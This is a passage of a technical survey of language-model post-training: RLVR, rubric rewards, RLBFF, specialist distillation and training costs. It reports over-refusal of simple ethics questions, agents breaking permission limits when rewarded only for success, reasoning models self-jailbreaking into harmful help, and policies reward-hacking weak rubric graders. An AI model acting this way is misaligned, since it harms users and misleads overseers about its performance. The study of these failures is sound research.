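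Cho and colleagues also offer a proof. Let *s* be the probability that a particular line of reasoning leads to a safe response and *g* the probability that it leads to a correct one. The optimal policy reweights each line of reasoning by *w* = *e*^(*g*/β), so the average safety changes by:

$$\Delta_{\text{safety}}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

The covariance and the average are over the reference model's responses. If correctness and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. But training samples only maths or code prompts, so neither the reward nor the KL penalty directly controls how the policy responds to a harmful request. That depends on how the network generalizes, which the proof doesn't cover.

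*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The starting models gave harmful answers to less than 5% of 313 harmful requests, compared with 60% to 95% for the reasoning versions. In 20% to 60% of the harmful cases, the model had reasoned its way into helping. For example, when asked for ways to steal customers' credit card details, one model suggested in its reasoning that the user might be a security professional. The models could still recognise harmful requests, classifying at least 95% of them as unsafe when asked.

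Many of these models learned to reason through SFT, so their behaviour is consistent with Cho and colleagues' results. Yong and Bach also found the behaviour in two models they describe as trained only with reinforcement learning, UniReason and Nvidia's Nemotron. But Nvidia built Nemotron on a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so earlier SFT may have caused the behaviour.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It compared GRPO-trained reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. The GRPO models had higher average toxicity scores (31.4% against 17.7%) and needlessly refused more simple ethics questions (15.8% against 0.5%). At least one of them, DeepScaleR, also started from a distilled model. On toxicity prompts, DeepScaleR's KL divergence from the instruction-tuned model was 346 and the distilled model's was 357, so much of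 the change probably came before GRPO. On average, distilled models refused even more of the ethics questions than the GRPO models (32.0%) but were less toxic (20.3%). GRPO may therefore have added some toxicity, although the two averages cover different sets of models.

Even SFT doesn't always make a model less safe. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained several models on harmless reasoning examples. The share of harmful answers roughly doubled in the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, to 20.3% and 25.3%, while their reasoning scores mostly held up. They didn't find this combination in the 14B version, or in Gemma and Ministral models of similar size. Results from one model family may not apply to another. A cleaner test would take one instruction-tuned model from each of several families, train it with RLVR alone,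 and compare its refusals before and after.

RLVR more clearly affects another kind of refusal, admitting that a question has no answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that PPO on maths problems could cut these refusals by more than 80%. Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, raised the refusal rate on new unanswerable maths problems to between 73% and 90% in three of four models. The rate barely changed in the fourth, a 1.5B maths model. Accuracy on ordinary problems usually fell by a few points.

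A small amount of safety data can also help a model keep refusing harmful requests. Yong and Bach added 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning examples used to train s1.1-7B, and the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests with no loss of reasoning accuracy. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that safety training after reasoning training restored safety but reduced accuracy. Mixing safety and reasoning data from the start may preserve more accuracy, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because they used different models and data.

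For agents, some safety rules can be checked as easily as a maths answer, because a program can compare the agent's actions with its permissions. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), agents with restricted permissions completed their tasks without breaking the rules in 72.9% of attempts before training. Rewarding only task success cut this to 25.0%, even though the agents had been told the restrictions. Training from the same starting point with a penalty for violations raised it to 91.7%. The penalty works because someone has decided in advance what the agent may do, but deciding in advance how a model should answer a question about paracetamol is much harder.

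## Rubrics, model judges and training recipes that mix rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a response. Mu and colleagues wrote safety rubrics that apply the same short list to every request of a given type. More recent work gives each prompt its own list, which turns a question without a single right answer into several yes-or-no questions. A language model can then grade every response during training, much as a program checks a maths answer.

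### From an open question to a score

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. The models saw a reference answer to each prompt and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake to avoid). The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average.

One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give over the first four hours to a patient with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood). A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq because correcting acidosis too quickly is risky. The table shows three of the seven criteria, the weight the researchers gave each label, and grades for two invented responses.

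| Criterion | Label | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | Important | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Mentions that the test results indicate severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |

If *c*ⱼ is 1 when the grader says yes to criterion *j* and 0 when it says no, and *w*ⱼ is the weight, the reward is:

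$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Response A gets (1.0 + 0.3)/2.0 = 0.65 and response B gets (0.7 + 0.3)/2.0 = 0.50. If the only criterion is that the answer matches the reference, the formula gives the usual RLVR reward, so Gunjal and colleagues describe RLVR as a special case of their method.

A response can fail an "Essential" criterion and still earn points. Response B could recommend three times the reference dose and get half marks. If the other responses in its GRPO group score lower on average, training makes B more likely. Multiplying scores, as OpenAI did in GPT-5's safety training, would prevent this.

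Scoring with a rubric still involves a lot of judgement. Someone chose the criteria, and the researchers set the weights by hand. The grader has to decide whether 130 mEq counts as "about 150" and whether an explanation is good enough. The rubric is also based on the choices in the reference answer, so a response that recommended starting with 100 mEq would fail the essential criterion even if another doctor would have chosen that dose.

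### What training on rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They tried both the weighted sum and a method in which the grader read the rubric and then gave the whole response a score from 1 to 10. The second method did best overall. Compared with a policy trained on 1-to-10 scores without a rubric, the policy trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by doctors, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Using one generic rubric for every prompt worked less well.

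A further experiment helps to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the grader saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |
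| A rubric by doctors | 34.8% |

The rubric and the reference answer each added about 8 points alone, and 12 together. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric version significantly beat grading against a reference answer, but the gap was 0.3 points on 1,000 prompts, which could easily be noise. More usefully, a model given a good reference answer wrote rubrics that worked about as well as the doctors' own.

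The weights seem to matter less than the number of criteria. Training on only the essential criteria gave 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric and 38.8% for the full rubric without the labels. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, which may be partly because of how some of them are worded. The researchers intended pitfalls to describe good behaviour, so that meeting one raises the score. But the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks", so a grader that took it literally would reward a response for leaving out the warning.

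Rubrics also made the choice of grader less important. Policies trained with graders of several sizes scored 25.0% to 27.9% when the graders used rubrics and 22.0% to 25.4% when they didn't. Rubrics raised scores most for the policy trained with the smallest grader.

The HealthBench gains may be inflated, because GPT-4o-mini graded the responses both in training and in the main test. Any response pattern that it wrongly scored highly in training would also have raised the test score. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more reliable, because that benchmark's questions have fixed answers.

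### Criteria from written human feedback

In *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) extracted the criteria from people's written comments instead of having a model invent them. They started with 40,821 samples, each with a prompt, two responses and up to three people's comments on each response. If someone wrote that some code would be better with inline comments, the extracted principle is "includes inline comments" and the verdict is no.

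DeepSeek-V3 extracted about 1.2 million principles, and had to quote the words in the feedback that supported each one. The researchers then filtered them:

- They dropped the 2.2% whose quotation didn't plausibly come from the feedback.
- They dropped "helpfulness", because it describes overall quality, and verdicts of "partially", which made up 13.8%.
- They kept a principle only if every other person who had commented on the response raised a similar one, as measured by a model that compares meanings.

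The last filter removed by far the most principles, leaving only about 100,000. A quality that only one of three readers cared about therefore never reaches the reward model. Merging principles that different people had raised about the same response reduced the total to 33,000, with 1,414 distinct wordings. The most common themes were clarity, accuracy and relevance.

Three volunteers checked 126 of the extractions. Their majority verdict matched the extracted principle 88.9% of the time, but they agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.447), so even deciding what a written comment implies about one principle involves some judgement.

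The reward model takes a prompt, a response and a principle, and predicts "Yes" or "No". The reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 90% and "No" 10%, the reward is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2.

Wang and colleagues compared this with a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on preferences between the same responses. RM-Bench and JudgeBench test whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, where better mostly means more correct.

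| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Binary, always asked about accuracy | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Binary, asked about a principle that suits the category | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Binary, suitable principle, reasons before answering | 86.2 | 81.4 |

Part of the advantage comes from choosing the right question. The researchers picked a principle for each category of test, and the Bradley–Terry model can't use principles. When they always asked about accuracy, the lead on JudgeBench shrank from 7.4 points to 2.0. Being able to change the question helps a developer who knows what to ask, but it isn't evidence that binary labels hold more information than preferences.

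The reasoning version did worse on a third benchmark, which tests qualities like clarity and lack of repetition. It scored 83.8%, compared with 91.6% for the faster version and 89.5% for the Bradley–Terry model. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models give too much weight to correctness because of how developers train them.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO on each kind of reward. The model's score on the second version of ArenaHard rose from 44.0% to 55.6% with RLBFF and to 47.5% with the Bradley–Terry model. The RLBFF run used the grader that reasons, so the 8-point difference may come as much from the reasoning as from the binary principles.

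### When the grader gives credit wrongly

GPT-4o-mini's grading mistakes matter a great deal. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with two graders, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic graded the same responses on the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

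Before training, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 8%. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the policy had just begun to get credit for. They counted credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, and weighted each criterion by its importance.

| Share of new credit that was wrong | Medicine | Science |
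|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, start of training | 39% | 63% |
| Weak grader, end of training | 65% | 75% |
| Strong grader, throughout | 15–21% | 19–28% |

New credit contains many more errors than the grader's 17% error rate would suggest, because the policy learns whatever the grader accepts. As real improvements become harder to find, more of what the policy learns comes from the grader's mistakes. Some of the wrong credit may be noise, since credit also counts as new when the grader happens to accept a borderline criterion that it rejected at the previous checkpoint. But the total scores show the same problem, as GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy with the strong grader was still improving at the end. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion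 parameters, also earned more wrong credit as training went on.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36% of them, the response met only part of a criterion. For instance, the bicarbonate rubric requires the response to use the patient's weight and three blood measurements, and a careless grader might accept the weight alone. In another 35%, the grader gave credit for something the response had only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The strong grader's mistakes had almost the same mix of causes, but it made about one-seventh as many.

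Running a panel of leading models throughout training is expensive, so the researchers looked for a warning sign that doesn't require one. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability of those responses with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns what the rubrics require. With the weak grader, they stopped converging or began to diverge within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The grader's own scores did not indicate when to stop.

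### When the rubric asks for the wrong thing

Better grading doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's responses with those of the medical policy trained with the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they could see the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they couldn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

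The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain and only 9% to things it should avoid. All seven criteria in the bicarbonate rubric are about what to include, even the pitfall, which concerns a missing warning. A response could meet all seven and add a false claim about another drug without losing points. In training, the policy met more of the criteria about content (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others. Its responses also became longer and contained more incorrect claims.

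This evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't retrain with better-balanced rubrics. The finding that quality fell also depends on three model judges. All three agreed that it fell, but their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges together provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

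A stronger grader removes most of the wrong credit, but an incomplete rubric needs new criteria. These are hard to write because a response can be misleading, bloated or subtly false in more ways than anyone can list. As with the safety rules, a person comparing whole responses may notice a flaw the rubric doesn't cover.

### Recipes that run in stages

Developers of general-purpose models usually combine several kinds of reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone. However, the controlled mixing experiments on small models gave less consistent results.

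Tülu 3 used SFT first, then DPO on preference pairs for general quality, then RLVR for maths and for instructions with checkable constraints. SFT has to come early because RLVR usually led to lower test scores when it started from a weak model. Putting RLVR last also makes sense, since its prompts covered only a few skills and the KL penalty kept the policy close to what it had already learned. Olmo 3, a 2025 model family that Lambert also worked on, kept the same order.

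DeepSeek-R1 gave reinforcement learning a much larger role. In Lambert's outline, its training had four stages:

1. SFT on reasoning examples, which R1-Zero helped to supply.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.
3. SFT on selected responses from the resulting model.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning.

Starting with SFT made DeepSeek-R1's reasoning easier to read than R1-Zero's. Rules and tests supplied the reward in the reasoning stage. The reward models for helpfulness and safety were added only at the end, so the policy had less time to exploit them.

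### Separate specialists for separate rewards

In staged training, each stage can undo some of what an earlier one taught. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls this the see-saw effect. Mixing every task into one stage avoids the problem of order, but Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explains that as the number of tasks grows, each one contributes only a few samples to each batch, so the policy learns less about it.

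Both companies therefore train specialists separately, each with its own reward, and then distil them into a single model. DeepSeek does the same in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), where distillation completely replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous model. The three recipes use similar rewards for checkable tasks but differ more on open-ended ones:

| Model | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
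|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Programs and a model judge for maths, code and logic; unit tests for software agents | A model judge with a detailed rubric and a reference answer |
| DeepSeek V4 | Rules and test cases | The policy itself, grading with a rubric |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Hidden tests for software; programs or a model judge for instructions | A reward model that reasons about two responses before scoring them |

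Some tasks call for judging both appearance and function. To train MiMo on web development, Xiaomi records a video of each generated page in use, and a vision model scores how the page looks and whether it works. Other specialist models need no reward, such as Nvidia's search specialist, which learned through SFT on examples of long searches.

DeepSeek now trains the policy to answer and to grade at the same time, instead of using a conventional reward model that outputs a single number. DeepSeek says this needs very few human labels and makes the scores more robust. Because the same network does both, it may give high scores to its own mistakes.

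Nvidia kept a separate reward model for chat and made it much larger, because stronger policies had become better at exploiting weaknesses in smaller reward models. It trained this model with RLVR, rewarding it for correctly predicting the scores and ranking of two responses, then used it to provide the reward for RLHF. Nvidia also mixed rewards when training its specialist model for factual accuracy. That model learns to admit uncertainty and follow instructions, but it also trains on some RLHF data so that its ordinary answers don't get worse.

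### How distillation combines the specialists

The student, which will become the final model, writes its own response to a prompt. The specialist for that subject then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. In the version that Xiaomi and Nvidia use, the advantage of token *y_t* is:

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{specialist}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

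If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gives it 0.4, the advantage is log 2 = +0.69, so the token becomes more likely. If the specialist gives it 0.05, the advantage is −1.39. On average this reduces the KL divergence between student and specialist. It amounts to the KL penalty from the shared objective, with a specialist in place of the reference model and no other reward. (Xiaomi can also add an ordinary reward for the outcome.)

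Verifiers and reward models therefore affect the final model only through what the specialists learned from them. Unlike in ordinary GRPO, the student gets a separate signal for every token. These are some of the results:

| Model and benchmark | Student before | Best specialist | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| MiMo, SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
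| MiMo, BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| MiMo, Arena-Hard creative writing | 90.1 | – | 86.2 |
| Nemotron, Terminal Bench (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| Nemotron, GDPVal (office work) | 28.9 | 49.5 | 46.7 |
| Nemotron, HLE (very hard exam questions) | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 |

Xiaomi writes that the method preserves the best specialist's performance in every domain, but its own results for web research and creative writing contradict this. In creative writing, no specialist was better than the student, and distillation still lowered the student's score. The before-and-after scores also don't show how much a longer stage of mixed reinforcement learning would have achieved with the same compute.

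The weak results on BrowseComp and HLE may have the same cause. MiMo's BrowseComp specialist was trained through SFT, and Nemotron's HLE specialist had extra SFT on solutions by a stronger model. Both specialists were trained on examples that the student wasn't. A specialist can only score what the student writes, so it can't teach an approach that the student almost never uses.

As a remedy, Nvidia tried giving the student a little SFT on the specialists' data before distillation. This raised its score after distillation from 35.3% to 46.7% on GDPVal and from 33.0% to 44.4% on BrowseComp, but made almost no difference on HLE. A little SFT seems to be enough to help the student learn a new way of working, such as how to organize a long search, but not difficult reasoning.

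*MOPD* (2026), named after multi-teacher on-policy distillation, gives a more extreme example of a mismatch. One maths specialist descended from the same model as the student. When the researchers replaced it with a stronger specialist from outside, two of the student's benchmark scores were about 6 and 14 points lower. A version that matched the specialist's probabilities for several likely tokens, not just the one the student wrote, collapsed after about 18 steps.

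That may explain a disagreement between developers. DeepSeek matches the specialist's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, because it found that using only the student's token made training noisy and often unstable. The model in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) learned from twelve specialists in the same way. Nvidia got worse results on some agent tasks with fuller matching. Many of its specialists had gone through their own SFT and so had drifted from the student. In the MOPD experiments, there was little difference between the two approaches when the specialists came from the same model as the student.

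*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes Nvidia's next recipe, which combines several of these ideas in the Super model. One stage of reinforcement learning mixes RLVR and RLHF and sends each response to the appropriate verifier or reward model. Nvidia then trains specialists starting from that shared model, which should keep them closer to the student. The chat specialist's reward is the average of its scores on separate criteria, whereas Nemotron 3 Ultra used one overall score.

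The order of training still matters within distillation. Nvidia found that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then fell, while others rose slowly. It therefore distilled mainly the agent and reasoning specialists first, then concentrated on chat and vision. In the second stage, a frozen copy of the student replaced the agent and reasoning specialists as the teacher, to keep the student from losing what it had just learned.

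## What each method costs and how it scales

RLHF and DPO need people or a model to compare responses, and RLVR needs someone to build tasks that a verifier can check. Training also takes compute, and a run can cost from about $50 to well over $10 million.

### The price of a comparison

Lambert's *Preference Data* estimates that a smaller contract for human comparisons costs about $500,000. The data company delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. Buyers usually throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones, because both sides are still working out what they want. Buyers hope to see the model improve by week four or five. Large developers spend millions, and some of the data never contributes to a finished model.

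Lambert doesn't give the number of comparisons in such a contract. If a contract covered as many prompts as InstructGPT's reward model was trained on (33,207), each ranked set of responses would cost about $15. HelpSteer3-Preference, one of the largest recent human preference datasets, has about 40,000 pairs, each rated several times.

Comparisons by a model are far cheaper than comparisons by people. For their summarization task, Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a comparison would cost about 6 cents with GPT-4 and 67 cents with a human annotation service. The model judged each pair of summaries twice, once in each order, reading about 830 tokens and writing 61 each time. Prices have fallen a lot since then. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) lists Meta's Muse Spark Open at $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million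 written. At those prices, the same comparison costs about a quarter of a cent, or about $260 per 100,000. If the model wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning each time, a comparison would cost about 2 cents.

This explains why many teams new to RLHF skip human data and use AI labels or a ready-made reward model, as Lambert notes. They still need some human labels to check whether the judge's judgments match people's.

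### Why comparisons age

Suppose the first batch of comparisons mostly pairs apologies that admit a mistake with apologies that make excuses. Once the policy always admits the mistake, those labels are much less useful. Further improvement requires labels showing which of two honest apologies is better, and raters haven't compared any such pairs.

Lambert therefore recommends collecting comparisons on responses from the current family of models. Meta did this for Llama 2, collecting its data in 14 stages. Data companies schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, so a team can't always wait for a better model before ordering more labels. It can end up paying for comparisons of responses from a model it no longer trusts.

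Ageing is mainly a problem for human data, because a model can label new responses within hours. It affects offline DPO most, lowering its quality somewhat, because offline DPO has no reward model to score the policy's new responses. An answer key doesn't age in this way, since the answer to the counting question is still 47 however the policy's style changes. But the question stops being useful once the policy always gets it right.

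### What DPO saves

DPO needs fewer models than PPO and no sampling. A common rule of thumb allows 16 bytes of memory for each parameter that is learning, which covers its gradient and optimizer state, and 2 bytes for each frozen one. For models with 7 billion parameters, that gives:

| Setup | Learning | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, value model | Reference model, reward model | 252 GB |
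| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 140 GB |
| GRPO with a program as verifier | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| Offline DPO | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |

These figures leave out temporary working memory and the extra copy of the policy that many online systems keep for generating responses. Because the responses in offline DPO never change, you can compute the reference model's probabilities once, store them and unload the model, which saves another 14 GB.

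DPO therefore has little memory advantage over GRPO with a simple verifier. Its larger advantage is that it doesn't have to sample responses during training. A policy generates a response one token at a time, but DPO can process all the tokens of a stored response in parallel. Online DPO loses this advantage because it samples new responses as it trains.

Even with PPO, compute was a small part of the cost of early RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues reported that PPO training of their largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. On Nvidia A100 chips running at 40% of peak speed, that would take about 11,500 GPU-hours, or about $23,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Even if the actual cost were several times higher, it would still be well below the price of Lambert's smaller labelling contract.

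Using a verifier instead of a reward model doesn't have to change the compute much either. The 4-billion-parameter runs by Yin and colleagues took about 1.2 to 1.6 GPU-seconds per response whichever reward they used, and each run cost roughly $50 at the same assumed price.

### A cheap check after a long rollout

Checking whether a response ends in 47 takes almost no time, but the policy has to write the response first. Lambert shows Microsoft AI's figures for a million rollouts from one day of a production run:

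| Task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Maths and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

A rollout's duration is different from its GPU time. A software agent spends part of its 93 minutes waiting for tests and other tools, while a competitive coding rollout has a single turn and spends nearly all of its 34 minutes generating text.

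Failed attempts add to the compute required. If a policy solves a software task 10% of the time, it needs ten attempts on average for each success, or about 15 hours of rollouts at 93 minutes each. With groups of eight attempts, 43% of groups would contain no successes and would give GRPO no training signal.

In synchronous training, slow rollouts also delay the update, which can't start until every rollout in the batch has finished. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which covers training on machine-learning engineering tasks, asynchronous training cut the average step from 97.0 minutes to 50.8 by passing each group of rollouts to the trainer as soon as it was complete. This could have let tasks that fail quickly crowd out slow ones, but in two runs the number of steps per task stayed within two of the median. Asynchronous training also means that some rollouts come from a slightly older policy. Lanchantin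 and colleagues' semi-online maths runs suggest that a short delay does little harm, at least on short problems.

Developers can also make a model cheaper to use by rewarding brevity. Reflection AI, an American company, penalized unnecessary tokens when it trained Beam. Its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that a naive penalty teaches a model to give up on the task, since that takes fewer tokens than solving it. The company addressed this with a very large amount of reinforcement learning, which made training more expensive.

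Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that run generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. That is about 4 GPU-minutes per rollout, well over 100 times as much as in Yin and colleagues' experiments. Beam uses about six times as many parameters per token, and the GPUs are different, but longer rollouts probably explain much of the gap.

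### Building and running the tasks

An environment for a software task needs a copy of the code, its dependencies, a sandbox to run it in, and tests that determine the reward. Reflection AI had to complete about 41 rollouts per second to finish 100 million in four weeks. If the average rollout took half an hour, about 74,000 were running at once.

Marshall reports that the company ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes, including those for evaluations and experiments, and that its fleet peaked at 883,006 virtual CPUs. That is 84 virtual CPUs for every GPU in the reinforcement learning run. Evaluations and experiments probably account for most of the sandboxes, unless a typical rollout used many sandboxes.

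All this also takes work to keep running. Reflection AI's report has parts on delivering software images, controlling network access and recovering from failures. The tests and answers need maintenance too, as Zhu and Kang's corrections to BIRD show.

Many environments have no complete automatic check, and Lambert notes that developers rely heavily on language models to grade rollouts in them. This grading requires extra inference after the policy finishes each rollout. Monitoring models' reasoning also adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers, according to an August 2026 OpenAI estimate that Lambert cites.

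It isn't clear whether compute or task building costs more. At $2 per GPU-hour, which is probably too low for GB300s, Beam's run would cost about $14 million. Lambert estimates that large agent training uses around a million environments, which would cost more than Beam's compute if each took more than $14 to build on average. But a developer can reuse environments for several models, while it must pay for compute on every run.

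### Reinforcement learning against pretraining

In GPU-hours, reinforcement learning now takes more than pretraining for some models. Lambert compares three:

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | More than 1.7 times |
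| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 4 times |

The GPU count and duration in Reflection AI's report match the 7.1 million figure for Beam. The ratio for Inkling 2 Small is less certain because Lambert estimated the GPU count. Its developer, Thinking Machines, published how long pretraining took but not how many GPUs it used.

A model can also have a high ratio because its pretraining used little compute. Inkling 2 Small has the highest ratio of the three, but its reinforcement learning used only about one-sixteenth as many GPU-hours as Beam's. Beam's reinforcement learning used about 50 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-R1's, and ran on newer, faster chips.

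GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the total arithmetic. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text one token at a time, and GPUs do less arithmetic per hour during generation.

Comparing the cost of one reinforcement learning run with that of one pretraining run can also mislead, because developers reuse base models. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, OpenAI paid for pretraining once and for reinforcement learning several times.

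These totals cover more than RLVR. DeepSeek-R1's final stage used reward models for helpfulness and safety. Beam's tasks include professional office work as well as maths and code, and Reflection AI had to run judges as well as the policy. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes three specialists: one for science and maths, one for coding agents, and one for helpfulness and safety. The training signals included human preferences. None of this shows how much compute went to verifiers and how much to model graders.

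### What runs out first

A reward model can score responses to new prompts without new labels, so a developer can increase compute for a while without paying for more comparisons, as Yin and colleagues did when they added chat prompts. But a longer run also gives the policy more chances to learn to exploit errors in the reward model. Eventually, the developer needs fresh comparisons or a better reward model. Nvidia made its reward model much larger for this reason.

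With a reliable verifier, the main limit on scaling RLVR is usually the supply of tasks that the policy solves only some of the time. Training uses up these tasks, because a problem that the policy solves half the time today may give no signal next week once the policy always solves it. A problem that is too hard now becomes useful only if the policy improves on related tasks.

Developers can make better use of the tasks they have. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, the team behind Kimi 1.5, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, scheduled problems by difficulty and filtered them during training to keep the updates useful. Someone still has to write harder problems, and for agents each problem may need its own environment.

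### How scores grow with compute

Microsoft AI reports log-linear improvement over thousands of training steps, meaning that each doubling of the number of steps adds about the same number of points. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps adds 3 points, the next 3 points take another 2,000 steps and the 3 after that take 4,000. Reflection AI also found "no sign of a plateau" as it increased compute.

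A percentage score can't grow like this forever. MAI-Thinking-1 already scores 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, which leaves only 3 points to gain. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues therefore fitted a curve that levels off:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

*R*(*C*) is the success rate after compute *C*, *R*₀ is the starting rate and *A* is the ceiling. *C*_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

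Suppose a policy starts at 20%, its ceiling is 70%, *B* is 1 and *C*_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours. The curve then gives:

| GPU-hours | Success rate | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 36.7% | – |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 8.3 points |
| 20,000 | 53.3% | 8.3 points |
| 40,000 | 60.0% | 6.7 points |
| 80,000 | 64.4% | 4.4 points |

The two doublings around the midpoint add the same amount, so a run that stopped at 20,000 GPU-hours would look log-linear. Microsoft AI's results are therefore compatible with a ceiling that its run hadn't come close to.

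Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for their experiments. For one run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half well. Some training recipes had higher performance ceilings than others, while details such as how to average the loss mainly changed how much compute a run needed to approach its ceiling. The recipe that performs best in a short test may therefore not be the best for a long run.

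The researchers measured success on held-out problems like those in training. Their *A* is the ceiling for one training recipe and one kind of problem, so it doesn't show how well a model could do with new tasks. The curve also doesn't apply directly to RLHF, where the reward model's score can keep rising after the responses have stopped improving.

### Costs side by side

The dollar figures below are Lambert's contract price and the calculation from Muse Spark Open's token prices.

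| Method | Cost of the signal | Compute | Usually the largest cost | What limits scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, human comparisons | About $500,000 for a smaller contract, with more as the policy changes | Up to four models, plus sampling | Labels | Fresh comparisons and the reward model's accuracy |
| RLHF, AI comparisons | From about a quarter of a cent each | Same as above | Compute | The judge's accuracy |
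| Offline DPO | Same prices as for RLHF | One or two models, no sampling | Labels, if people provide them | Comparisons of responses the policy no longer writes |
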